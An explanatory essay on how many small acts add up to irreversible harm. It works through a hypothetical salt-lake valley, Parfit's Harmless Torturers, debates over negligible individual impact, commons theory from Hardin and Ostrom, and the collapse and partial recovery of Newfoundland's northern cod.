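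The argument is consistent with giving up an option when the gain is large enough. If draining paid 15 a period, the council should drain at once, even knowing that it might regret it. The 5 also depends on the news arriving whether or not anyone drains the wetland. If the council could learn what the land is worth only by draining a corner of it, that would be a reason to start draining.

The council also has to be able to act on what it learns. If its members have come to regard keeping the wetland as a sacred duty and would never drain it, whatever they found out, the news is useless to them and keeping the wetland is worth only 20. Memetic lock-in can remove the value of an open option in this way without changing the wetland itself.

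Dry farming had a similar value in the valley. In year 10 almost nobody wanted to do it, and a household that gave it up was better off that year. But the household also lost a fallback in case the lake failed. Since the lake was falling steadily, that fallback was probably worth much more than the households thought.

### Getting in but not out

Mathematicians call a state absorbing if a system that enters it can never leave. The salt lake is an absorbing state because the example assumes it is permanent. The loss of dry farming is another if nobody wrote the method down and nobody can rediscover it before the food runs out. In real cases, it may be hard to tell an absorbing state from one that people leave very slowly.

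An absorbing state is dangerous even when the chance of entering it in any one year is tiny. Suppose a society has a 0.1% chance each year of falling into one. Its chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Over 10,000 years, the chance drops to less than one in 20,000.

If the yearly risk of entering a bad state is still 0.1%, but a society in that state has a 10% chance each year of recovering, it will spend only about 1% of its time there in the long run.

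The 37% figure depends on the risk staying the same for 1,000 years, which nobody can know. If the risk instead halved every century, the society would have about an 82% chance of *never* falling in. So a society is bound to lose its options eventually only if its yearly risk doesn't shrink fast enough.

### Is a lost option a harm?

The wetland example shows that losing an option can leave people worse off, but not that harm consists in losing options, which is a much stronger claim. David McFadzean makes a claim of this kind in a series of self-published essays about how a superintelligent machine would have to treat other agents. One of them, *The Non-Harm Invariant* (2025), defines harm as "the non-consensual collapse of another agent's option-space".

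The valley households' option-space has certainly collapsed without their consent, which seems to fit McFadzean's account of harm. But the account also needs a baseline, since almost everything people do slightly reduces what others can do. *Risk Is Harm* (2025) distinguishes ambient risk, which people inherit as part of a shared environment, from imposed risk, which is any net increase that an agent causes above that level. On this account, only imposed risk counts as harm. Raising someone's chance of death from 2% to 8% is a harm even if they survive, but driving responsibly past a pedestrian is not.

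Whether a household harms its neighbours then depends on what counts as ambient. If the baseline is a lake from which nobody draws, every household imposes a risk on all the others. If the baseline is the valley in year 20, with a thousand households drawing as usual, another year of the same adds no risk. McFadzean's wording favours the second baseline. He measures harm against "the risk landscape they already occupy", describes ambient risks as systemic, and includes the risk from a well-engineered power plant, so a risk can be ambient even if people created it. He also says that people lose the protection of his ethics only if they knowingly and materially increase someone's risk for instrumental reasons. Ten weeks spread over 40 years may not be material, and people who draw water for supper are not using their neighbours as a means to anything.

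A harm that everyone contributes to slightly can go uncounted because the baseline already includes it. McFadzean could avoid this by setting the baseline at the amount the streams put back, but he would then need a view about fair shares, as other accounts of harm do.

*The Axionic Injunction* (McFadzean, 2025), which lists ChatGPT as a co-author, puts more weight on irreversibility. It defines an action as harming an agent if it irreversibly forces the agent out of the range of states in which the agent can make sense of the world and act. Agents may compete and acquire resources, but not when this destroys other agents who could have been left to coexist. The definition works well for the prospector who ruins a lake by drilling one hole, but poorly for the households, because none of their actions forces anything on anyone.

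The consent condition causes a different problem. McFadzean holds that a change is not a harm if the affected agent consents to it, even if it leaves the agent with fewer options. But parents in the valley were willing to stop teaching dry farming. A population could lose every alternative to its present ideas through changes that its members accepted one at a time. It would be strange to conclude that they or their children had agreed to the result.

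A more basic objection is that having options may not be valuable in itself. Gustafsson argues this with an example in which sensible people can disagree about whether to buy insurance or go without. If freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, a person who can choose between the two has more valuable freedom than a person who is forced to buy. Adding an offer of free insurance can't make that freedom less valuable. But no sensible person would choose either of the other options over free insurance, so having all three is no more valuable, as freedom, than being given free insurance with no choice. It follows that someone forced to take free insurance has more valuable freedom than someone forced to buy it, even though neither has any freedom of choice.

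Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice is valuable only for what it leads to. The philosopher Thomas Hurka would deny one step of the argument, because he thinks even options that nobody sensible would take are worth having, since a person with ten options can say no to nine of them. Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee who may lower her own salary to any figure she chooses, where it's hard to see how the extra options do her any good.

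Gustafsson seems right about the employee, but this matters less for the valley because the households' loss was not equivalent to a pay cut. Even if options are valuable only for what they lead to, dry farming was valuable as a way to survive without the lake, including in years when nobody used it.

### Options people are better off without

The economist Thomas Schelling showed that losing options can help someone, and gaining them can harm them, when other people respond to what that person is able to do. A cashier who plainly can't open the safe is safer than one who can, because there is less reason to threaten them. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly has no steering wheel wins, because the other driver has to swerve.

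*How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* used a computer simulation to test how often players gain from losing an option. Its author generated random two-player games and worked out what rational players would do before and after one player lost an option. That player typically gained in less than a third of games, while the other player gained in about half. Because the payoffs were random, these figures don't show how often people gain from losing options in real life, but the second is a reminder that someone else often benefits from the loss.

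Gerald Dworkin, a moral philosopher, argued in 1982 that more choice can also be worse, because choosing takes effort and people become answerable for what they could have chosen differently. David Velleman similarly argues in *Against the Right to Die* that a widely recognised right to die would harm some people who never use it. *Making Suicide an Option* (2009) explains the idea with a dinner invitation. Someone who wants to stay at home can simply do so until a friend invites them out, but then they can stay only by refusing. In the same way, people who are offered help to die can no longer stay alive by default, and may feel that they have to justify staying alive.

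These examples show that losing an option is not always a harm. They are much weaker evidence that losing *all* one's options might be harmless. The driver without a steering wheel still wants to get home, and the guest who would rather not have been invited still has an evening to spend as he likes. The cashier is safer only because a robber can see that threats are useless. A lake does not respond to such signals, so its water still turns salty if the households become helpless.

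Fewer options can also be better in a more relevant way. A rule that limited each household to drawing 0.8 units a year would take an option away from all of them, but it would keep the lake fresh. New options can also destroy old ones, as the lake did with dry farming. Giving the households as many options as possible each year could therefore leave them with none.

Velleman also draws a distinction in *Against the Right to Die* that fits the two processes quite well. He separates a patient's capacity for self-determination from the patient's opportunities for it, meaning the choices available and the means to carry them out. Resource deprivation mainly takes away opportunities. The households in year 41 can still think clearly about what they would do with fresh water. Memetic lock-in damages the capacity to use opportunities that may remain, so adding more would not help.

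### What "all" means

Losing all options can mean that people have no options at all, none worth having, or none that leads back to what they had before. One of these can be true without the others.

Living people almost always have some options. A prisoner can pace his cell or sit down. In year 41 a household can walk along the shore, argue about whose fault it was, or save its last barrel for the children. A count of these options might be large, and the household's empowerment would be well above zero. Unless a diffuse process has killed people, the claim that it has left them with literally no options is probably an exaggeration.

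When we say people have lost all their options, we usually mean something closer to having no options worth having. Gustafsson notes that, for the philosopher Joseph Raz, options add to the value of a person's autonomy only if they are good enough. The households clearly have no such options. But a lack of good options can be temporary. People in a town cut off by floods may have nothing worth doing today except wait, and be back to normal when the road opens next week.

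People can live comfortably even when none of their options leads back. Members of a rich society might choose among thousands of jobs, foods and places to live, but no longer be able to question the values by which they choose. Measured by the number of options, they would be very free, and they might have everything they want. They would still be in an absorbing state, one they could not leave. Some writers count such a permanent dead end as an existential catastrophe even if the people in it are content.

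In the salt valley, foreclosure is total because the households have no option worth having and no way back to one. The rich society certainly has no way back, but it is unclear whether its options are worth having. Its members would say they are, because they judge by values they can't question. To decide for them, we would need a standard they would reject and a reason to think our own values are not just as fixed.

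## Whether acts with negligible effects can be wrong

After the lake turns salty, any household in the valley can defend itself with a short argument:

1. An act is wrong because of its effects only if it makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. No single household's drawing made anyone worse off.
3. So no household acted wrongly because of the effects of its drawing.

Each of the thousand households can say that its own water use has a negligible effect on the lake, so by this argument none of them acts wrongly. But the argument applies only to acts that are wrong because of their effects. A household that promised to draw less water and broke its promise would still have acted wrongly, even if keeping the promise would not have helped the lake.

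Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes "collective impact" contexts, where the outcome depends on what enough people do and no one person's act seems to matter. Most philosophers who write about these cases want to reject the argument that individual acts therefore don't matter, but they disagree about which premise is false. *What Is the Point of Helping?* notes that some accept the argument and treat such outcomes as unfortunate situations for which no individual is at fault.

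### Seventy-three days

The second premise is false in the lake case. If one household never draws water, the lake lasts 73 days longer (40.2 years instead of 40). Each of the other 999 households gets those extra days, so together they gain about 200 years of one household's water, while the household that abstains gives up only 40.

Smaller cuts in water use have proportionally smaller effects. Each unit left in the lake keeps it fresh for another 1.8 days, during which the thousand households draw five units. If a household fills ten buckets a day, each bucket makes the lake turn salty about 43 seconds sooner, which adds up to twelve hours across its 999 neighbours.

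The household could weaken its claim to say that it made nobody *appreciably* worse off. The first premise would then have to be that tiny effects on each person can't make an act wrong, however many people they reach. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, lists this premise among the five mistakes Parfit identified in people's moral arithmetic.

Some philosophers would defend the retreat, because they think that small benefits to many people can't outweigh a large burden on one. Giving up the lake would cause the household 40 years of hard farming, and no neighbour would gain more than 73 days. Parfit replied by imagining a repeated choice between giving one person an extra year of life and giving each of a million people an extra minute. If the choice is made a million times, with a different person in line for the year each time, always choosing the year gives everybody one extra year.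 Always choosing the minutes gives everybody a million minutes, which is nearly two years. If every round is worth the same, giving the minutes must also be better than giving the year in a single round.

Each household that stops extends the lake's life by more than the one before, which strengthens the case for restraint. The first household to stop adds 73 days. If 100 households have already stopped, the lake will last 80 years, and one more adds about 295 days.

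This is also why it doesn't help to hold each household responsible for a thousandth of the ruin. Chappell explains the mistake with an example. Suppose a group can save 100 lives without your help, and you could save ten others on your own. If you join the group, you can claim a share of the 100, but the ten others die.

### A small chance of a large loss

Many harms increase in steps. A shop that orders chickens by the crate can sell most of a crate without any effect on the farm, and then one more sale triggers the next order. Kagan (2011) argues that acts in such cases can be wrong because of their expected effects, meaning each possible effect multiplied by its chance. An act with a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a loss to 1,000 people has an expected loss of 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1, the same as a certain loss to one person. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) applies this reasoning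 to buying meat. If one purchase in every N causes the deaths of N more chickens, the expected effect of buying one chicken is one death, even though most purchases cause none.

The argument replaces the first premise, because it makes an act's wrongness depend on what the person had reason to expect. Parfit's 1988 draft has an example that shows why this is sensible. Some miners are trapped, equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B, and floodwater is rising. Closing the first gate saves ten of them if they are in A and none if they are in B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. We should close the third gate, although we know that one of the others would save more.

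*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (Budolfson, 2018) disputes this use of expected effects on the grounds that real systems contain slack. Shops throw away unsold stock and wholesalers hold reserves, so a small change in sales may never reach a farm. The chance that one purchase triggers any change can then be far below 1 in N.

Suppose a wholesaler sells an average of about 10,000 chickens a week, with a standard deviation of 250, and cuts its order by 1,000 only if sales fall below 9,000. One customer's decision matters only if sales would otherwise be exactly 9,000, which is four standard deviations below the average. If sales follow a bell curve, the chance of that is about 1 in 1.9 million. The expected effect of buying a chicken is then about 1/1,900 of a chicken.

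A defender of Kagan can reply that the usual figure changes over time. If it has fallen to 9,100, the chance rises to about 1 in 680, which is higher than Kagan's argument needs. A customer who doesn't know current sales should average over the possibilities, and may again get about 1 in 1,000. But people often have some idea of sales, and Budolfson seems right that nobody can assume the average chance applies without looking at the system.

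While the lake is falling, every bucket taken lowers it further. If the valley had 700 households, the lake would fill until it overflowed, and an extra bucket would then harm nobody because it would only reduce the overflow.

### The Harmless Torturers

The hardest cases for the second premise are acts that certainly change something, but nobody can feel the change. In Parfit's best-known example, each of a thousand torturers used to turn a switch many times on a machine attached to a different victim. The victim couldn't feel any single turn, but together the turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain perceptibly worse.

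Parfit thought the torturers were acting just as wrongly as before, and offered two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a little to the pain of a thousand people and causes great suffering in total. The other is that each torturer belongs to a group who together cause great suffering, even if his own act adds nothing to it.

Kagan denies that every step could be imperceptible. A victim who is asked "Are you in pain?" says no when the machine is off and yes at the thousandth setting. The answer must change somewhere in between, so Kagan concludes that at least one setting must feel different from the one before. Each torturer then has some chance of causing that step, which makes this another case where a single act might trigger a perceptible harm.

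Nefsky replied that this overlooks how vagueness works. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, although removing all of them does. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, agrees with her and describes a victim who is asked at every setting whether it feels different from the last and whether he is in pain. At one setting the victim says that it feels the same and that he is not in pain. At the next he again says that it feels the same, but that he *is* in pain. Spiekermann thinks both reports can be accurate. People may be unable to tell neighbouring shades of paint apart in a long series and still see that the series runs from green to orange.

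Chappell replies that two pains can differ even if the victim can't tell them apart. If each of the thousand settings felt exactly like the one before, the last would feel like the first, which it doesn't. So some neighbouring settings must feel different, even if the victim can't tell which. On average, each press adds a thousandth of the full pain to each of a thousand victims, which totals as much pain as fully torturing one person.

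Chappell's argument works if every setting produces one definite feeling. Someone who agrees with Nefsky can reply that pains are vaguer than that, and there may be no fact about exactly how bad a pain is. Spiekermann discusses an idea from Voorhoeve and Binmore that might help decide this, which is to compare each setting many times with quite different ones and record how often the victim gives each answer. Two settings that feel the same side by side might still produce different patterns of answers.

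The lake case depends less on this dispute, because the harm is a loss of water rather than a feeling. A family whose lake turns salty 43 seconds early loses 43 seconds of fresh water whether or not anyone notices.

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, criticised Parfit for treating pain as the model for all harm. A small dose of a toxic chemical may cause no pain but still damage cells in ways instruments can detect. An act can also harm someone by raising their risk, as pressing the torturer's button does by moving the victim nearer to the point where the next jolt hurts. She cites an estimate that one rad of radiation causes about 0.0002 cancers. At that rate, giving 5,000 people one rad each would cause about one cancer, although nobody would feel the radiation.

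She also thought that relying on groups of acts gives contributors an easy excuse, because each can say that the other acts needed for a perceptible harm never happened. American nuclear tests exposed about 400,000 servicemen to fallout between 1951 and 1962, and by her account the government used this defence when they or their survivors claimed compensation. Courts had awarded benefits to only ten men.

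Her proposal makes it much easier to say what a single contributor does, but it counts a huge number of acts as harmful, because almost everything people do slightly raises somebody's risk. It therefore needs a further rule about which risks people may impose.

An act can also be wrong when its harm is too small to measure. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, reports a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a company treats its waste before releasing it. Untreated, the waste would cause cases of a very rare cancer, which everyone could trace to the company. Treated, it causes as many cases of a common cancer, raising the rate from 10.0% to 10.5%, which is too little to stand out from normal variation. The treatment hides the company's victims among the other patients, which hardly makes what it did less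 wrong.

### Why Parfit changed his mind

McMahan traces how Parfit moved away from the second explanation, which appeals to what the torturers do together. In the first printing of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit recommended this explanation because fewer people would object to it, although he believed in imperceptible harms. In a 1987 reprint he wrote that he preferred to appeal to single acts, and by the 1988 draft he had given up the appeal to groups altogether.

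One of Parfit's reasons comes from a story about a torturer's nephew who gets a turn on the machine during a visit. The machine is already half primed, and his uncle tells him that lightning did it, but perhaps other torturers did. The nephew is adding to what a group does if torturers primed it, and acting alone if lightning did. The victims suffer the same either way, so Parfit thinks the moral objection to pressing the button must be the same.

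He also doubted that the appeal to groups could work without considering the effects of single acts. We identify the members of the harmful group as the people whose acts affect the victims, however slightly, so we are already relying on those effects. We might divide the total harm by the number of members to work out how strong a reason each has to stop, but this gives the wrong answer whenever one more act does more or less harm than the average. If 200 households at the lake stop together, they save it for good, but the first to stop adds only 73 days.

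Overdetermined cases had been Parfit's main reason for appealing to groups. In 1988 he dealt with them by considering what people have reason to believe. If stopping requires no sacrifice, and there is the slightest chance that enough others will stop, each person should stop, since it can't do any harm and might help. If there is no such chance, and stopping does require a sacrifice, one person who stops may only make things slightly worse by bearing a pointless burden. Parfit's later view therefore excuses some contributors. This is a real drawback, though perhaps an acceptable one, since it applies only when a person can be sure that stopping would achieve nothing.

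Parfit still thought it useful to remind people of what they do together. A driver in Los Angeles who doesn't repair his exhaust filter may find it hard to feel that he is doing anything serious, and it may help to remember that he and other drivers are making people ill. But Parfit preferred an exercise based on the work of the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which we imagine that the whole effect of our act falls on one person. A household at the lake would imagine taking 200 years of water from one neighbouring family. Parfit held that if the total effects and their final distribution are the same, it makes no moral difference whether a thousand people each harm one victim or each slightly harm all thousand victims.

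McMahan agrees that it doesn't matter whether the torturers work together, but he thinks the total pain each one causes can't fully explain why their acts are wrong. He imagines a thousand people who each give a barely perceptible shock to a thousand victims, with no victim in common, so that a million people each feel a mild annoyance for eight hours. Each person giving shocks causes the same sum of small pains as a Harmless Torturer, but what they do seems much less wrong, even if each had five thousand victims. McMahan thinks the torturers act worse because each knowingly and intentionally adds to somebody's agony.

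Parfit could reply that a thousand people in agony is a worse outcome than a million people mildly annoyed, so the torturers' acts do more harm. If McMahan is right, when a household draws water in year 35, its act is worse than its 73 days alone would make it, because it knowingly adds to its neighbours' ruin. But unlike a torturer, the household doesn't intend the harm, so his explanation only partly fits the households.

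### Contributing without making a difference

The replies so far are mostly attempts to show that a contributor's act has some effect, contrary to the second premise. One can also accept that the contributor made no difference and deny the first premise, that an act is wrong because of its effects only if it makes someone worse off.

Petersson separates what an act causes from the difference it makes. Suppose a man eats bad salmon and then has an unrelated brain haemorrhage, and either would have killed him at the same moment. Neither made him die any sooner, but it would be odd to say that neither was bad for him, since each started a process that was leading to his death. The same could be true of two gunmen who fire at once. Petersson doubts that the gunmen harm their victim even together, so he thinks anyone who still condemns them should point to what each shot tends to cause.

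Petersson's real-world example is the collapse of the cod off Newfoundland. He thinks it quite likely that the collapse was overdetermined, so each crew might truthfully have said that the cod would have disappeared just as fast without its catch. A crew is connected to the collapse because its fishing tended to wipe out the cod, whether or not the crew belonged to the fishermen's union.

It is less clear why a tendency should count against an act if it changes nothing for anybody. Petersson argues only that people who condemn acts in overdetermined cases are committed to something like the view that it should, without claiming this himself.

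Nefsky argues that people can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. She rejects the assumption, shared by Kagan and those who consider such acts innocent, that an act can play no useful part if it makes no difference. Roughly, she holds that an act can help if the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way.

In Parfit's water cart example, wounded men are lying in the desert, and each of many people can pour a pint of water into a cart that will go out to them. One pint, shared among a thousand men, gives each of them a drop that he won't notice. On one view, pouring a pint still helps, because the men may go thirsty if too few people pour. If the cart is already full, another pint only makes it overflow and doesn't help.

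This describes very well how people ordinarily talk about joint efforts. It is harder to say why anyone should care about helping in this sense if the men will be exactly as thirsty whether or not one particular person pours. Nefsky can answer that relieving the thirst is a good enough reason to take part in relieving it. Kagan would probably say that taking part matters only if the person's pint might change something.

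Spiekermann tries to keep wrongness tied to making a difference by counting the difference a person could make together with others. If a victim never feels one extra press but always feels two, each torturer's press belongs to pairs that the victim would feel. When the other torturer might or might not press, Spiekermann says that pressing adds to the expected harm. If the other 999 buttons are already down and nobody can release them, the last press adds nothing, and he thinks it isn't wrong. This contradicts Parfit, who thought that the nephew acted wrongly however the machine came to be primed. Spiekermann's view is hard to accept for the last torturer, because he is still trying to hurt someone. It is more plausible for a man who pours a pint into a river that is already flooding a town.

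Walter Sinnott-Armstrong doubted in 2005 that any of these principles would condemn a single trivial emission of greenhouse gas. His example was a Sunday drive for pleasure in a car that burns a lot of petrol. One drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for the harms of climate change, and he could find no defensible principle that made it wrong. He still thought that governments should act and that people should press them to.

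One reply is that the drive is too small a unit to judge. Spiekermann cites John Broome's estimate that one person's lifetime emissions in a rich country wipe out more than six months of healthy human life, and notes that a flight from London to New York emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide. Even if a short drive has no detectable effect, the driver's emissions over a year may do real damage. Säde Hormio makes a similar point in a paper summarised by Campbell and Torpman (2024) in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*. She argues that most joint outcomes build up over time, so we should look at patterns of behaviour and at whether people's conduct fits the values they claim to hold.

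These replies explain why a person should emit less but not which drive to give up, and perhaps they don't need to. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, argues for an "imperfect" view of what individuals should do about climate change. Philosophers call a duty imperfect if people must take it seriously but can fulfil it in different ways, as with giving to charity. Under such a duty, a household at the lake would have to draw much less water over the year but could still draw any particular bucket. Sinnott-Armstrong could then be right about the Sunday drive, and someone who drives every day could still be acting wrongly.

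### When nobody can undo the result

A household that draws too much can make up for it by drawing less later, but only before the lake turns salty. A unit left in the lake in year 30 keeps it fresh for just as long as a unit left in year 1.

The permanence of the harm doesn't by itself make it any worse for one household to draw water. If the lake is certain to turn salty, the household affects only when that happens, and 73 days of fresh water are worth the same whether the salt will last ten years or forever.

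But the future is rarely so certain. Suppose the households will eventually agree on a quota that stops the lake falling, and are equally likely to do so at any time in the next 100 years. The quota saves the lake only if it comes before the salt, so the chance of success is 40%. If one household never draws water, the chance rises to about 40.2%. That household has a 1 in 500 chance of saving the lake for a thousand households, which equals, in expectation, saving it permanently for two of them. If people could reverse the salt, a late agreement would still bring the lake back, and the household would only have spared its neighbours some time without water.

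The figure depends on how uncertain the timing of the agreement is. If everyone knew it would come in year 20, there would be 20 years to spare, and one household's restraint would not affect whether the lake survived. The same would be true if everyone knew it would come in year 60, long after the lake was gone.

Dry farming is different, because a single household could keep the skill alive and teach it to the rest after the lake failed. That household prevents a total loss if nobody else has kept the skill, though its effort may be unnecessary if others have. If each of the other 999 households independently has a 1% chance of keeping the skill, the chance that none of them does is about 1 in 23,000. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance that none does is about 37%.

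In practice the chances are not independent, because households copy one another. A family that sees no one else sowing without lake water has good reason to think it is the last to do so. Whether anyone can live in the valley after year 40 may then depend on whether that family teaches its children this method.

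## How ordinary use deprives people of resources

Ordinary fishing can use up a resource, fencing can close it off, and shopping can raise its price beyond what some people can afford. A remedy for one of these losses may do nothing for another. For example, a catch limit can save the fish without helping a family that can't afford them.

### The sixty-first boat

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagined a pasture open to every herdsman nearby. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the money from selling it, a gain of nearly 1 unit. The extra grazing does about 1 unit of damage, but all the herdsmen share it, so with 50 equal herds he bears only 0.02 units. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals.

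On these figures, the group loses about as much from the first extra animal as that animal brings in. The ruin comes later, because each new animal does more damage as the grass thins, while its owner still bears only a fiftieth of that damage.

Economists had already explained this problem in fishing. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Design Principles of Robust Property-Rights Institutions*, credits H. Scott Gordon and Harold Demsetz with stating it clearly before Hardin, and Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's version widely influential but conceptually flawed. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) traced most overfishing to the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, the surplus an owner could charge for access.

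The rent disappears because boats keep joining after the fleet's total profit has peaked. Suppose that when *n* boats work a fishing ground, each catches fish worth 100 − *n* a day, and a day's fishing costs each boat 20. With 40 boats, each catches 60 and the fleet makes 1,600 a day after costs, which is the most it can make. But a 41st boat would still clear 39, so it joins. With 60 boats, each catches 40. A 61st boat catches 39 and clears 19 for its owner, but it lowers the catch of each of the other 60 boats by 1, so together they lose 60.

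Boats keep joining until there are 80 and each catches just enough to cover its costs. Together they land fish worth 1,600 a day, a third less than the 2,400 that 40 boats landed.

In this example, the fishers end up poor but the fish survive, because nobody pays to send out an 81st boat. So open access doesn't by itself lead to total loss. The outcome is worse if scarcity raises the price of fish or sonar makes the last shoals cheap to find. It can be much worse if the fish stop replacing themselves before fishing becomes unprofitable.

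### When less fishing is not enough

Below a certain size, a fish stock's growth rate can fall as the stock shrinks, which biologists call an Allee effect. Fishery managers have usually assumed instead that a depleted stock grows fastest, because each fish has more food and space. On that assumption, a few years without fishing should repair most of the damage.

Predators are one possible cause. If they keep eating nearly as many cod as the stock shrinks, they kill a larger share of it. *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect* examines this mechanism in the southern Gulf of St Lawrence, where the death rate from causes other than fishing more than tripled in two decades. A rate that high could wipe out a stock even without fishing.

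In *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod*, Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022) looked for a threshold in the cod of St Pierre Bank, off the south coast of Newfoundland. They fitted four models to estimates of the spawning stock and its young from 1959 to 2017. The two models that allowed for an Allee effect did much better than the standard ones. Their estimates of the threshold were about 86,000 and 90,000 tonnes of spawning fish, a little under half the largest stock on record. When the researchers halved the upper limits they had assumed for some model parameters, the estimates fell to about 62,000 and 65,000 tonnes.

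That leaves managers with a wide range of possible danger points. The evidence for an Allee effect was also weak until the mid-1970s, because there were few data from years when the stock was small. People may have to push a stock below its threshold to find out where the threshold is. Fisheries and Oceans Canada, the government department responsible, considers the St Pierre Bank stock to have been critically low since 2000.

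Temperature may also affect whether a fish stock recovers. *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery* (Sguotti, Otto and colleagues, 2019) models cod stocks with an equation whose equilibria satisfy Z³ − βZ = α. Z is a rescaled measure of stock size that can be negative, α depends on fishing, and β depends on sea temperature.

Suppose that heavier fishing lowers α and that β is 3. As α falls, the stock shrinks gradually until α reaches −2, then drops abruptly to a much lower level. If fishing eases enough to bring α back to −1, the stock stays low. It recovers only once α rises past 2, which requires cutting fishing far below the level the stock withstood before the collapse. If β is negative, there is no sudden drop, and the stock can recover along the same path it followed down.

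Of the 19 collapsed stocks that Sguotti and colleagues studied, two had recovered, six were recovering and 11 were still depleted. Their model generally fitted the records better than simpler models did. But a good fit to a few decades of records doesn't prove that a depleted stock will never return, and at least one stock has since done better than many people expected.

### The northern cod

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland and once supported one of the world's largest fisheries. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock declined, partly recovered in the 1980s, and collapsed in the early 1990s. In 1992 the government imposed a fishing moratorium, and roughly 30,000 people lost their work. The spawning stock reached its lowest point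 in 1995.

Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds in 1977 and set quotas, so the fishery wasn't purely open access. But government scientists overestimated the stock, and ministers let crews catch too much.

Fishing may not have been the only cause. The department links the collapse of the surrounding ecosystem to extreme cold as well as overfishing. It estimates that the death rate of older cod from causes other than fishing peaked around 1992–94, at a level that would kill about 92% of them in a year (an instantaneous rate of 2.5). In 2025 the estimate was about 23% a year (a rate of 0.26).

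In 2022, Perälä and colleagues wrote that the cod stocks off Newfoundland had not recovered after 30 years of greatly reduced fishing. Two years later the government lifted the moratorium and authorised total removals of 21,317 tonnes for the 2024–25 season and 42,867 tonnes for the next. It then raised the catch limit from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes (Government of Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). The new limit is about 7% of the catch in 1968.

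The department now puts the stock in its "healthy" zone, with a 70% chance that this is right. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) objects that the label mostly reflects lower benchmarks and upward revisions to the estimates, and that officials would have called the same amount of fish critically depleted a few years earlier. The department partly agrees, acknowledging that its assessment of the stock has improved by more than the change in the weight of fish supports.

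But the campaigners go too far when they deny any meaningful increase. In the department's latest estimates, the spawning stock grew from 284,000 tonnes in 2022 to 542,000 at the start of 2026, and the uncertainty ranges for those two years don't overlap. One problem with the model behind these estimates is that fishers have returned fewer tagged fish than expected. Nobody knows why, so the scientists left out the tagging data from 2020 onwards.

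The recovery could also stall. The department estimates a 36% chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if removals stay at the 2025 level. That chance rises to 53% if removals double and falls to 21% with no fishing. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991 and have not returned to their earlier numbers.

It would probably have been wrong to declare the northern cod permanently lost in 2010, but other stocks have not come back. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) estimated the spawning stock in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence at 30% of the level below which it counts as critical. The stock has been below that level since 1990.

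A 32-year closure can be a permanent loss for the people involved, even if the fish return. A deckhand who was 30 when the fishery closed was 62 when it reopened. By then, many people had left Newfoundland and others had found work catching crab and shrimp. These alternatives kept the loss from being total, which makes this case very different from that of a lake nobody can leave.

### Rules made by users

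Hardin thought people could avoid ruin through "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". Many of his readers took this to mean that a government had to step in. Ostrom spent much of her career showing that the users of a resource often make and enforce their own rules for using it.

In *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom recalls an early case in which water companies, cities and oil firms in California were pumping a coastal groundwater basin faster than it refilled, so sea water seeped in. The users met every month in a water association, fought each other in court, and campaigned for a public district to replenish the basin. They eventually agreed to limit pumping.

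Ostrom also tested the problem in a laboratory with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker. Eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one, whose return fell when the group put in too much. The group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens into the shared investment. Game theory predicted 64, and players who couldn't communicate put in even more. When the researchers let players talk, they overused the shared investment less and earned more, even though nothing forced them to keep their word.

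Field studies support this. Edella Schlager examined 44 groups of inshore fishers and found that 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a place and how. Shui Yan Tang compared irrigation systems and found that over 70% of those run by farmers performed well, against about 40% of those run by government agencies. These samples don't show how often users succeed in general, because the researchers had screened more than 500 case studies for the few that recorded enough detail. Groups that destroyed their resource quickly may also never have been studied.

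Successful groups used such different rules that Ostrom stopped looking for ones that worked everywhere and looked instead for broader conditions that long-lasting systems shared. In these systems, people know who may use the resource and where it ends. The rules suit local conditions, those who benefit more also contribute more, and most users can help to change the rules. Somebody answerable to the users watches their conduct and the state of the resource. Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences, and there is a cheap way to settle disputes. The government has to respect the users' right to make rules, and large resources need several layers of organisation. A later review of about 100 studies found that roughly two-thirds supported these conditions.

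The northern cod fishery met few of these conditions. The fish ranged over a huge area, fleets from many countries caught them, and most crews had little say in the quotas.

Even good rules leave open how much users may demand of one another. A rule that cuts everyone's catch by 20% can save the fish and barely affect a trawler company, yet ruin a family with one small boat. A rule about who may use the resource can be harsher still, because it saves the resource for members by keeping everyone else out.

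### Enough, and as good

John Locke argued in 1689 that people can make unowned things their own by working on them, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. In one of his examples, a man takes a long drink from a river. Nobody else can complain, because they still have a whole river.

Locke's condition that people leave enough for others works well for one man drinking from a river, but badly for a thousand people drinking from a small stream. If we judge each drink separately, nobody breaks the condition until the stream is nearly dry, because everyone before then left plenty of water.

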